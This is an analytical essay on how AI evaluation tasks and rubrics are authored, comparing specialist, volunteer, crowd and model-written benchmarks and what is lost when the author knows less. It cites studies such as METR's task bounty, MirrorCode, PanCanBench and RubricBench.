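METR closed the bounty to new submissions in November 2024. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason. A possible reason, though this is a guess, is the burden of checking strangers' tasks. METR still invited people to get in touch with ideas and offered to hire people to develop tasks on contract, which kept outside authors involved but let METR choose them before they started work.

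*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) describes a problem with the payments. The contributor had written a task for HCAST, the largest of the three sets of tasks that Kwa and colleagues used. METR timed skilled people on most tasks, but nobody it timed had completed this one, so its estimate of the task's length relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited. Both contributor and tester earned more if the tester reported more hours, and those hours also fed into METR's estimates of what AI models could do. At the advertised rate, two extra hours would have been worth $600.

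abstractapplic reported honestly and trusted the tester to have done the same, but was uncomfortable that METR had to rely on this. The resulting estimates were also odd: METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one. A specialist on the same terms would have had the same incentive to exaggerate. An evaluator can avoid the problem by paying a fixed price, or by having people with no stake in the answer do the timing.

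abstractapplic reconstructed METR's analysis without the tasks whose lengths were estimated, to see how much the estimates mattered. The trend barely changed and still pointed to models completing month-long tasks before 2030. METR may have corrected the reported times well, or most of the excluded tasks may have been too hard for any model at the time, so that their exact lengths made little difference. In the second case, errors would matter more as models improved. METR said that by January 2026 it had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

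Another of abstractapplic's checks shows that a forecast becomes less reliable when an evaluator has too few tasks. It kept only the 32 HCAST tasks that METR classed as fully private, and the projected date for month-long tasks moved to 2039. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that using 32 of the 170 tasks would make the error bars about √(170/32), or 2.3, times as wide. All 32 were also too hard for models older than GPT-4, so the trend could be fitted to only a third of the period, which roughly tripled the uncertainty in its slope. Together, these effects made the error bars 6.9 times as wide. After abstractapplic restored METR's short private tasks, the date moved back to mid-2030.

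Kwa explained that high-quality tasks were so expensive that METR had made about as few as it could while keeping error bars acceptable. It had spent over $150,000 on timing people, on top of the bounty. By January 2026, METR acknowledged that putting quality before quantity had left it without enough long tasks to test new models. Supporters of a wider pool can fairly cite this shortage as a drawback of being selective.

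But a wider pool of task creators would not have removed the cost of timing people on the tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

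### Volunteers

Some projects get contributions without paying for them. Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 70 AI evaluations, is a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Abbas and colleagues, who maintain it, organise volunteers into five-week groups, each with one technical manager and five to ten engineers. Volunteers begin with a written plan for the evaluation's scope and scoring, which the manager and another volunteer review. They then work in pairs to check each other's code on part of the data. Automated tests catch some faults, and people also read the logs to make sure a model or a person could complete the tasks.

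These volunteers mostly convert published evaluations to run on shared software. The questions and scoring are already set, so the work is more like labelling than authoring. The maintainers can also check results against the published ones, and they investigate if a model's score differs by more than 5%. Such differences are fairly common because the original publications often leave out settings. To limit costs, volunteers often run only 10–20% of the data or spend at most $100, which can miss rare but important cases. Abbas and colleagues found that deciding whether an evaluation was good enough to include took careful analysis and, in many cases, expertise in its field.

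Terminal Bench accepts new tasks from outside contributors, so its reviewers usually have no published score to match. They have to work out whether a low score means the task is hard or flawed. A contributor who knows an unusual area of computing can add a task that none of the maintainers would have thought of, but the maintainers may have trouble judging it, as Bercovich found.

Large pools also produce many tasks that reviewers reject. At the 35% yield of *AcademiClaw*, an evaluator would have to review about 1,400 tasks to get 500. If specialists did all the reviewing, the wider pool would save them time only if reviewing a task took them less than about a third as long as writing one.

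## The case for models drafting and specialists correcting

Writing a full task about Anna's home sale, with her records, a reference answer and a rubric, might take a tax adviser an afternoon. If an AI model drafts it, the adviser only has to read the draft, notice that it doesn't mention August 2027, and add a line. Supporters of the third approach want to use specialists this way.

The approach relies on specialists recognising faults that they would not have thought to list. As with tasks from a wider pool, whether it saves them time depends on how long a correction takes and how many drafts are worth correcting. If a specialist needs *w* hours to write a task and *c* hours to read and correct a draft, and a share *y* of the drafts end up usable, then correcting is quicker when

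*c* / *y* < *w*

### Rewriting answers from critiques

*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) describes a trial of this approach at Microsoft on business briefs, which are short reports on a company's finances, competitors or prospects. The researchers compiled 520 questions about listed companies, such as what T-Mobile US's average profit margin was over the past five years. They put each question to three popular chat models with web access and kept all three answers.

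In the first stage, 411 finance and business professionals compared the answers side by side, each seeing about ten questions. For each question, they chose the best answer for content, for format and overall, and said whether the question was relevant to their job. They also wrote what they liked about their favourite answer and what would improve it. The researchers collected 3,853 critiques in 21 days, with 3 to 11 per question.

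In the second stage, these comments were put into a form a model could use. The researchers sorted the comments from a pilot round into themes by hand, and a model condensed the comments on each question into a list of what readers liked and what they wanted changed.

In the third stage, a model added the findings to a draft rubric and rewrote the answers by two methods. In critique-based refinement, it received the condensed comments and checked whether the answer already did what each one suggested before making a change. In vote-based refinement, it received only which answer had won and which had lost, and had to infer what made the winner better and what good practice in the field would be.

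Participants received $15 for ten questions, which comes to about $6,200 in total, or $12 per question, before the recruitment company's fees and the researchers' own time. Sessions lasted 20 to 30 minutes, so the professionals together spent roughly 16 to 24 minutes on each question. Ling and colleagues estimate, without giving a source, that an expert would need two to four hours to write one answer. If they are right, critique takes between a fifteenth and a fifth of that time. At 20 minutes per draft, an evaluator could discard five out of six drafts and still use only two hours of professionals' time for each usable one.

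The researchers recruited another 100 professionals to test whether the rewriting had worked. They used the 50 questions on which the first group had agreed most strongly about the best answer. For each question, the new group rated that answer and its two rewritten versions from 1 to 10 without knowing which was which.

| | Original | Critique-based | Vote-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 6.87 | 7.33 | 7.29 |
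| Median rating | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Questions on which this version had the highest mean | 18 | 22 | 10 |

Both rewritten versions did significantly better than the original, and the difference between them was not significant. The gains were small, since the means differed by less than half a point and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about two points. The analysis also treated the 500 evaluations as independent, although each participant contributed five, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

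Rewriting made the best answers worse. Originals rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average, while the weakest gained up to 4, and the correlation between an original's rating and its gain was −0.90. Ling and colleagues think that unnecessary restructuring made the good answers less specific, and they suggest refining only answers below a quality threshold.

Regression to the mean would produce part of that correlation. Each original's score is an average of about ten ratings, so it is typically off by about 0.7 points. When raters are too generous to an original, its score rises and its apparent gain falls by the same amount. If the original and rewritten scores were unrelated and equally spread out, with no improvement on average, the correlation between original score and gain would still be −1/√2, or about −0.71. For unrelated scores to produce −0.90, the rewritten answers' scores would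 have to vary only half as much as the originals', which could easily happen if a model made similar changes to everything. An answer rated near 10 also has almost no room to improve. The advice to leave good answers alone is probably sound, but the damage is probably smaller than 2.2 points.

### Whether the critiques can replace expert writing

Ling and colleagues conclude that critique is a viable alternative to having experts write the answers. But no expert wrote an answer in the study, so the study only shows that model answers were better after rewriting than before. It also didn't test whether a model could improve the answers without any feedback. That comparison matters because the vote-based method, which used none of the written comments, did almost as well as the critique-based one. A model simply told to improve each answer might have done as well.

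The researchers recruited people who regularly read or write analytical briefs, but did not require deep knowledge of accounting or valuation. In the blind test, 29% of the evaluations came from people who said the question did not apply to their job. These people saw less improvement in the critique-based versions (0.3 points, against 0.5 for everyone else), which weakly suggests that relevant experience helps people see what a revision has added.

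They also worked fast. In the pilot, the three answers to a question averaged about 1,480 words in total. Someone who spent two or three minutes on a question would have to read 500 to 740 words a minute, at least twice the usual pace, and would have no time left to choose, comment or check a figure. Most probably skimmed. Their suggestions for improvement averaged 12 words, and nearly a third were blank or no longer than five words.

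Skimming may be enough to judge whether a brief is well organised, but it is a poor way to catch a wrong profit margin or a missing deadline. Ling and colleagues recommend their method for judging how useful and well presented a document is, and advise against relying on it where facts and figures need precise checking. They add that showing answers side by side may draw attention to structure, which could have favoured the rewritten versions because critique-based refinement changed or added tables in more than 80% of answers. The study is good evidence that a professional can express a preference in minutes, but correcting an answer thoroughly may take much longer.

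A related weakness of the rubric is that it leaves out whatever was special about each question, because it was built from what hundreds of questions have in common. Its five dimensions are depth, clarity and brevity, organisation, summaries and comparison tables, and citations. Ling and colleagues accept that these may seem intuitive but argue that their value comes from how consistently they appeared across questions. An answer to Anna that omitted the August 2027 deadline could still do well on four of the five, and a grader would mark it down for depth only if they already knew about the deadline.

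### Specialists who set the task first

Specialists in the Microsoft study had no say in what to ask, which limits what their corrections can achieve. Improving an answer can't add a difficulty to the question. If Anna's records showed that she had sold in 2025, no critique of the answer would make the question test whether a model identifies her deadline.

In *DOLOMITES*, Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues had specialists decide on the tasks before any model wrote a draft. They recruited 266 people from 25 fields, each with formal education in the field and at least three years' work experience. Each person described two writing tasks from their job as if teaching a beginner. They gave the task's purpose, its steps, the information needed to start and the sections of the finished document, and could add notes on common mistakes. The researchers kept 519 descriptions, which ranged from drafting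 a legal petition to planning radiotherapy for a cancer patient. Other experts in each field judged about 76% of the tasks likely to be part of regular work.

A model then searched the web for relevant documents and used them to write up to ten examples of each task, filling in plausible details. The specialist who had described the task picked the best of four versions and corrected it with the help of a model's critique of the draft. The researchers allowed 20 minutes per example at $20 an hour, or about $6.70 each. They ended up with 1,857 examples.

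About 85% of the drafts already had the right structure and most seemed factually correct, but many lacked detail. In a random sample of 100 examples, specialists had added facts to 88 and updated facts in 65. Corrections made the average example about 50% longer. So specialists fill gaps in drafts as well as tidy the prose, at least when they have chosen the task themselves. We can't tell from these figures how many gaps they missed, and again nobody wrote examples from scratch for comparison. The drafts came from Bard and Gemini Ultra, Google models that are now several generations old. Drafts from current models would need less correction, but specialists might also find the remaining faults harder to spot in fluent, detailed text.

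The specialists had less influence on the scores. Malaviya and colleagues used AI models to compare answers, and checked the results against their own preferences rather than the specialists'. The best AI judge agreed with the researchers on 67% of pairs when ties were counted, while two researchers agreed with each other on 75%. The specialists would have had more influence if researchers had drafted rubrics and specialists had checked them.

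### Tasks from existing programs

For some kinds of work, nobody needs to write or correct an answer because something that produces the right one already exists. *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, is a benchmark of this kind. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates its first announcement to April 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates the full version to June.

Each task starts from an existing program that people operate by typing commands, such as gotree, a toolkit for biologists. The model receives the program's documentation and some example inputs. It can run the program any number of times but can't see the source code or use the internet. It must write a new program that behaves the same way. The grader runs the new program on hundreds or thousands of inputs and checks that its output is identical to the original's. The original program therefore replaces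 the specification, reference answer and rubric that an author would normally write.

Epoch AI still had to collect the inputs, which it took from the programs' own test suites and real-world data or generated with help from models. It hides 34% of the tests on average, so that a model can't pass by storing a table of the right outputs, and scores the new program in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. The same tests work for any programming language, so the 22 public programs make 132 tasks across six languages.

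The time a person would need to rebuild an existing program can't be inferred from the program itself. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, which has about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would take between 2 and 17 weeks. The range is wide because human timings are lacking. The programs are also public, so models may have seen their source code in training. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs without such signs and failed to rebuild others that had them. This suggests that memorisation was not the main reason for success, though it may have helped.

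Exact comparison gives every difference equal weight. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one that involved a niche command for date annotations. Epoch AI requires a program to pass every test, so these versions count as failures, just as a program that barely runs would. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex tasks.

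A similar benchmark shows that someone still has to decide which tests are fair. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) also asked models to rebuild programs from documentation, but had AI agents generate the tests by trying many inputs. None of the nine models they evaluated fully solved a task. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critique of the benchmark, points out that the tests for one biology program cover two commands that its documentation never mentions. The original program gives the correct output for them, but a model has no reasonable way to learn that they exist. MirrorCode reduces this problem by giving models example inputs that show what the tests will cover.

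Checking that outputs match is also a poor measure of how well the code is written. Yang and colleagues found that models tended to put everything in a single file, unlike human programmers. Such a program might cost much more to maintain over the years than a well-organised one, yet both would get the same score, and adding more input tests won't fix this flattening.

The method works best where a trusted system can produce the right output for any input and the whole job is to match that output, as in converting data from one format to another. Tax software could check a model's calculation of Anna's gain for any closing date, but it would not warn her about a date that nobody had entered. Legal advice, lesson plans and patient handovers have many acceptable versions, and the one on file may not be the best. Old case files can help specialists write such tasks, but a file only shows what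 followed from the advice the client received, not what would have followed from other advice. The method also can't test whether someone can work out what a client needs, because that was settled when the existing program was written.

### When models write the whole evaluation

Software has so many usable records that agents can now find them and build the tasks too. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) starts from a researcher's short description of the desired benchmark, such as a bug-repair benchmark that uses real bugs from popular, actively maintained Java projects. One model turns the description into precise rules, such as at least 100 stars on GitHub, and a second model checks them. Agents then search for past bug fixes, build a task from each one and run it in a fresh environment. The program must fail a test before the fix and pass it afterwards, so the original programmers'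 fix again supplies the answer.

BenchMeUp built 198 tasks of four kinds, at an average of $0.79 in model costs and 36 minutes each. Existing tools could run on 96% of the 196 tasks it packaged, but a task that runs can still test the wrong thing. When Bouzenia and Pradel checked all 198 against their sources and the original descriptions, 91% met every requirement. Codex, a general coding agent given the same descriptions, met every requirement in only 10 of 200 cases. The researchers also inspected 40 BenchMeUp tasks by hand and found defective checking scripts in six. A fault rate of 15% may be tolerable for a rough comparison of tools, but it is far too high for measuring 99% reliability.

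Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, automated the writing of questions about images and audio. Their system takes a sentence or two about what to test, finds datasets that people have already labelled, and writes new questions from them. It can also use a model's wrong answers to make the next round harder. Using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to write the questions, the system produced 16 benchmarks of 200 questions each. Human reviewers judged 98.2% of the questions to be answerable and to have correct reference answers.

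That figure deserves some caution because the reviewers had help from GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that wrote the questions. The reviewers also aren't required to have training in the subject, although one of the benchmarks includes questions about how to sample a possible brain tumour. A reviewer without medical training may have little basis for rejecting a confident explanation from the model.

GPT-6.1 Sol also came first or tied for first on six of the seven image benchmarks, with scores between 91.5% and 98.5%. It may be the best of the models tested, but a model that writes the answer key has an advantage, because the key is likely to contain the model's own misunderstandings of the subject. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found this kind of bias in machine translation. When a model both wrote the test and graded the answers, it ranked itself first, and higher than other models ranked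 it.

*Silencer* (2025) separated the bias into parts. To isolate the effect of the answer key, for example, the researchers paired human-written questions with the model's answers. The key contributed most, followed by the model's choice of topics and then its writing style. A specialist with limited time should therefore check the answers first, then the range of topics, then the wording.

Even a test with a correct answer key may be too easy. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests that people had written. AI researchers who compared the two versions often preferred the model's questions and edits because they followed the guidelines more closely. Yet most models scored higher on the new versions. On the test about quantities, o3-mini's score rose from 74.3 to 90.9. On the test about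 negation, the models' ranking also changed, with GPT-4o moving from last of five to first, although the samples were small enough for chance to explain some of the change.

The newer system's results differ from those of GPT-4 Turbo, which is an old model. Models scored 5.8 to 72.7 points lower on Xiong and colleagues' new questions than on the source material for six of the benchmarks. Models can now write questions that are hard for other models. But a question may be hard because it requires real understanding or because it is obscure, and low scores don't show which.

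Human review does little to settle this if it checks only surface qualities. For *OpenSkillEval* (2026), which generates tasks for AI agents automatically, four senior language-processing researchers rated 100 tasks for fluency, coherence and completeness. The average was above 2.98 out of 3 on each. The five-line home-sale task would probably have scored as well.

There is some evidence that human correction greatly improves a model's work. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) audited tests in Icelandic, including unchecked machine translations. Fewer than 10% of the sampled questions were valid in the translation of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. A set of questions that a model had written and people had corrected was much better, though it still contained errors. The comparison does not isolate the effect of correction, because translating an English test into Icelandic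 creates problems that writing a new one avoids.

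## What is lost when the author knows less

One way to see what is lost when an author knows less is to compare what people with different knowledge write for the same assignment. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) set the prompts themselves, then asked dietitians, mathematics teachers, lay people and AI models to write criteria for scoring the answers.

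### Criteria from specialists, lay people and models

The specialists were five registered dietitians, averaging twelve years' experience, and five mathematics teachers, averaging eight. None had written criteria for evaluating a model before. Of the ten lay people, five had received professional dietary advice and five had received help from a tutor or teaching assistant. The five models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

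Each field had three prompts. The nutrition prompts came from someone choosing a breakfast cereal, a woman with Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, and a man who wanted to lose weight. In the mathematics prompts, students asked for a hint, for feedback on a wrong solution, and for an explanation of the quadratic formula. For each prompt, participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria, then about fifteen reading three model answers and revising or adding to their list. The models also worked in these two stages.

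The dietitians' criteria contained facts that were not in the prompts, such as limits on added sugar and acceptable calorie deficits. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians also wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each about asking follow-up questions to learn more about the person, while the lay people and the models wrote none. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, so that the student could try it before getting more help.

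Lay people cared more about whether they could use the answer, and asked for plain language, clear headings and foods within their budget. The models mostly restated the prompt. For example, one model wrote a criterion requiring clear dietary advice "tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease", which repeats the prompt's description of her and adds nothing about food.

Counting criteria by topic would hide most of these differences. On dietary information, the dietitians wrote an average of 5.0 criteria before seeing any answers, the lay people 5.4 and the models 10.0. Lay people also wrote more than the dietitians about which foods to suggest. All three groups thought of the right subjects, but only the dietitians regularly specified what a good answer would say about them.

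The groups became more alike after reading the answers. The dietitians initially wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterwards wrote an average of 4.2 each. One answer began by telling the user that the cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then added a criterion requiring this. A model's criteria did not include identifying the cereal's high sugar content until one of the answers had done so. Criteria like these can reward later answers for resembling the ones the criteria writer had read.

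Reading answers also helped people notice faults. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The models did not add criteria about missing or mistaken content. These findings support the argument that specialists recognise faults they would not have listed in advance. But they also suggest that specialists should write a first list of criteria before seeing any answers, as Szymanski and colleagues recommend.

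People who know less about a subject may be more easily swayed by a model. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers asked people to reconsider their assessments of long answers where a model judge had disagreed with them. Those whose expertise only roughly matched the question deferred to the model significantly more often than those whose expertise matched it closely.

Szymanski and colleagues had only five people in each group. They generated the models' criteria in August 2024 with a short, simple prompt, and current models would probably do better. The lay people had no training and only ten minutes, whereas a less experienced creator who writes tasks for a living would have time to look things up. They also didn't test whether the different criteria would change any model's score.

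### Two answers about breakfast cereal

The person asking about breakfast wants to eat less added sugar and more fibre, and to control their blood sugar. They ask whether a certain cinnamon cereal is a good choice and what they could eat instead. One dietitian's criterion was that the answer should recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for both fibre and protein. Daily values are the reference amounts on American food labels: 50 grams of added sugar, 28 of fibre and 50 of protein. A serving must contain less than 10 grams of added sugar and at least 2.8 grams of fibre and 5 of protein.

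Suppose that two answers list every ingredient and nutrition fact for the cinnamon cereal and explain at length how its added sugar could affect blood sugar. They differ only in the substitute. The first recommends a honey and oat cereal, the second a bran cereal with nuts. These figures are invented:

| Per serving | Dietitian's threshold | Honey and oat cereal | Bran cereal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added sugar | Under 20% | 12 g (24%) | 4 g (8%) |
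| Fibre | At least 10% | 2 g (7%) | 6 g (21%) |
| Protein | At least 10% | 3 g (6%) | 6 g (12%) |

The next table shows how the answers score on the dietitian's criterion and on two others from the study, one written by a lay person and one by a model.

| Criterion | Answer recommending honey and oat | Answer recommending bran |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian: recommends cereals within the three thresholds | Missed | Met |
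| Lay person: gives every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Met | Met |
| Model: assesses the added sugar and its potential impact in detail | Met | Met |

Someone who followed the first answer would replace one sugary cereal with another and believe they had solved the problem. The lay person's and the model's criteria are both reasonable, but under either, this answer scores the same as the better answer.

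The example is deliberately simple. Both authors wrote other criteria, and a lay person who asked for a low-sugar substitute would have helped to distinguish the answers. A grader who knew about nutrition might also mark the first answer down, but the evaluator would then rely on the grader to supply what the author left out.

The dietitian's thresholds also lose some detail. A cereal with 1% of the daily value for added sugar passes, and so does one with 19%, but one with 21% fails for one more gram of sugar. Another dietitian might have drawn the line elsewhere or given partial credit.

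### How the distinctions disappear

In the cereal example, a criterion that set a threshold ("under 20%") becomes one that only names a topic ("discusses added sugar"). The same thing can happen when an evaluator replaces specific criteria with general ones that suit many questions. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which describes a reusable set of criteria for health advice, includes instructions for people checking whether general criteria cover specific ones. Under these instructions, a criterion calling for a sputum culture and a urine antigen test counts as a match for one calling for "the appropriate tests and imaging". Both concern the same subject, but a grader who didn't know which tests were appropriate could pass an answer that recommended the wrong ones.

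Models often cover the right topics with the wrong content. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on writing long professional documents, such as summaries of legal cases, using checklists that experts had designed or validated. The models produced content for over 67% of the required checklist items. But when the content also had to agree with an expert's reference answer, the best model scored only 26.8% on a measure that combines accuracy with completeness. A rubric that checked only for topics would have made these models, which are now old, look far more competent than they were.

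Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how much difference specific facts make. They took 490 pairs of answers to medical questions, one correct and one containing a convincing error, and scored both with the same rubric. Their measure of success was

share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher + ½ × share of ties

A rubric that can't tell the answers apart gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. On the errors that were hardest to detect, detailed rubrics reached 0.792. The researchers then removed every criterion that checked a specific medical fact, and the result fell to 0.662. They also reported how many pairs were tied, so we can work out the rest:

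| Result on the hardest errors | Full rubric | Without fact-checking criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer scores higher | 77% | 47% |
| Tie | 4% | 39% |
| Wrong answer scores higher | 19% | 14% |

Removing the facts made the rubrics give correct and wrong answers the same score, which is a clear case of flattening. It did not make them score the wrong answer higher more often. A model had written the detailed rubrics with access to background information about the correct answers, so the facts don't have to come from a specialist, though someone has to know which ones to look for.

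An author who knows less can also leave out conditions and ask only for general advice. For example, an author who doesn't know about Anna's August 2027 deadline might require the answer to "recommend considering the timing carefully", which almost any answer would satisfy.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human author's rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so an answer that assumed 3% and calculated a figure passed, while one that asked for the rate failed.

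In another of their examples, the model's rubric treated a hard case as a typical one. The user wanted a program that converts every possible query from one database language to another, which isn't realistic. The human rubric rewarded an answer that admitted this and handled a stated subset of queries. The model's rubric specified which software library to use, as if this were an ordinary programming job, and favoured an answer that falsely claimed to cover every query. The general rubric in the Microsoft study lost unusual cases in a similar way.

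Authors who write many tasks in a hurry also tend to repeat familiar patterns. The best-known example is in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which studied tests of whether a model can tell that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers built SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, by reading captions and writing three sentences for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false.

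Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program to sort the workers' sentences into the three kinds without seeing the captions. It was right about 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. Workers had often made a sentence false by adding a word such as "nobody", and made one true by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "person" for "man". A model could learn these habits and score well without comparing each sentence with its caption.

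Those workers wrote very large numbers of sentences to the same short instructions, so the habits may have come more from the assignment than from what they knew. A specialist who wrote hundreds of tax tasks from one template might develop habits too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar test on current rubrics, in which a program given only the rubric's text predicted model judges' verdicts better than chance. This may be simply because some criteria are much easier to meet than others.

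### The same answers under different rubrics

Flattening matters to an evaluator only if it changes scores or decisions. In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) tested this with 282 questions that patients and relatives had sent to a pancreatic cancer charity's helpline. Oncology fellows, doctors training as cancer specialists, wrote one set of rubrics, and GPT-5 wrote another from the same guidelines. The researchers then scored 22 models with both sets.

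Scores were 17.9 points higher on average with GPT-5's rubrics than with the fellows', but 18 of the 22 models moved by at most one place in the ranking. Someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one would therefore have made the same choice with either set. The stable ranking isn't surprising, because the models differed widely in ability, scoring from 46.5% to 82.3% on the fellows' rubrics.

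Who writes the rubrics matters more when deciding whether a model is good enough. A hospital that required a score of 90% before letting patients use a model would have rejected all 22 models on the fellows' rubrics. On GPT-5's rubrics, it would have accepted at least Grok-4, which scored 95.2%. High scores also leave less room to separate the best models. The top model changed from OpenAI's o3 on the fellows' rubrics to Grok-4 on GPT-5's.

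Expertise may not explain all of the 17.9-point difference. Two fellows wrote separate rubrics for each question, a model merged them, and a third fellow decided what to keep, while GPT-5 worked alone. Several authors usually think of more requirements than one, regardless of their expertise, and a longer list is harder to satisfy.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on individual verdicts. They gave model judges 1,147 pairs of answers and asked which was better, changing only the source of the rubric. These are the results for three of the seven judges they compared in this way:

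| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the judges' own rubrics helped only a little. Writing more of them didn't help. With up to 32 model-written rubrics per question, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%, but it reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric. The five rubric-generation methods the researchers analysed recovered between 26% and 54% of the human authors' criteria.

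The researchers chose pairs that would be hard to judge, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. The gap would be smaller on ordinary pairs. The human authors also had more than their knowledge to help them, since two people wrote criteria for each instruction and a senior reviewer combined them. Most of the instructions came from general conversation, coding and science, and the authors were not necessarily specialists. The study therefore shows that people wrote better rubrics than these models, but not that specialists write better ones than other people.

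Other comparisons fall between these two. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports correlations of 0.33 to 0.55 between answers' scores under model-written and human-written rubrics. The best results came from models that had seen human rubrics for similar questions. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026), models that looked up medical evidence before writing criteria produced rubrics with an average gap of 8.7 points between answers, compared with 5.0 for GPT-4o's rubrics. Both results suggest that much of what models lack is information, which an evaluator can sometimes supply.

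*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) found that models' rubrics agreed with clinicians' rubrics about as well as the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. The study tested a product that turns recorded medical appointments into notes. Canvas Medical makes the product and employs several of the researchers. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians and one model wrote rubrics, and the researchers used them to rank ten notes.

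They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the share of pairs of notes that two rubrics put in the same order is

share in the same order = (1 + tau) / 2

On the first four versions of the product, clinicians agreed with each other more than with the model. On the last three, they agreed with the model about as much as with each other (tau of 0.42 to 0.46 with the model and 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians). A tau of 0.4 means that two rubrics order 70% of pairs the same way.

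Part of this convergence came from scores nearing the maximum. The median had risen from about 84% to about 95%, so the rankings depended on smaller differences, on which clinicians were more likely to disagree. The assignment also suited a model, because the rubric had to check whether the note recorded what people had said in the appointment, and the model had the transcript and the patient's chart. Anna's records, by contrast, don't include the fact that a sale can fall through. An author's experience probably matters most when judging the answer requires knowledge that isn't in the files.

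### What specialists get wrong

Lay people can notice faults that specialists overlook. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, lay people, unlike the dietitians and teachers, wrote criteria about visual layout before seeing any answers. They also asked for foods they could afford. An accurate meal plan is no use to someone who can't afford it or can't follow the instructions, so a rubric that ignores these things also causes flattening.

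Some of the specialists' own criteria look doubtful. In one of the algebra prompts, two cars start 120 miles apart and drive towards each other at 40 and 60 miles per hour. The student has to find where they meet, and begins by setting the two distances equal:

40*t* = 60*t*

The student then divides and gets *t* = 2/3 of an hour. One teacher's criterion was that the answer should tell the student they had made an error in solving for *t*, and had divided when they should have subtracted. But subtracting 40*t* from both sides gives 0 = 20*t*, so the cars would meet before they had moved. The real mistake is the equation itself. The distances should add up to 120:

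40*t* + 60*t* = 120

The cars meet after 1.2 hours, 48 miles from where the slower one started. An answer could satisfy this criterion and leave the student just as confused, though the teacher may have covered that confusion in another.

One dietitian wanted the woman with Crohn's disease to calculate her daily fluids in ounces by halving her weight in pounds, which gives 75 ounces, or about 2.2 litres, for a 150-pound woman. This may be a sensible rule of thumb, but a grader who applied it strictly would fail any answer that gave a different figure, so an evaluator would want clinical guidance to support it. Bercovich's rule about citing an authority would apply to specialists too.

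Specialists also have trouble turning their judgement into criteria. In the study by Shah and colleagues, each clinician chose the best and worst of several notes and then wrote a rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if an automated scorer consistently rated the best note higher than the worst. Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics (53%) passed. The scorer may have caused some of the failures, but the test was easy because the clinicians had chosen the best and worst notes before writing their rubrics.

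They may also misjudge how much each criterion should count. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics from GDPval and Terminal Bench gave more weight to less essential criteria. However, the "expert panel" that decided what was essential was a model playing five characters. The researchers work mainly at Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services. The result is a reason to check the weights, but only weak evidence that the specialists set them badly.

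The most serious problem is that even clinicians can't anticipate every mistake. Farrow and colleagues inserted single errors into answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, two of which have rubrics written by large panels of clinicians. The errors included wrong doses, missed warnings and false reassurance about urgent symptoms. Doctors and other clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

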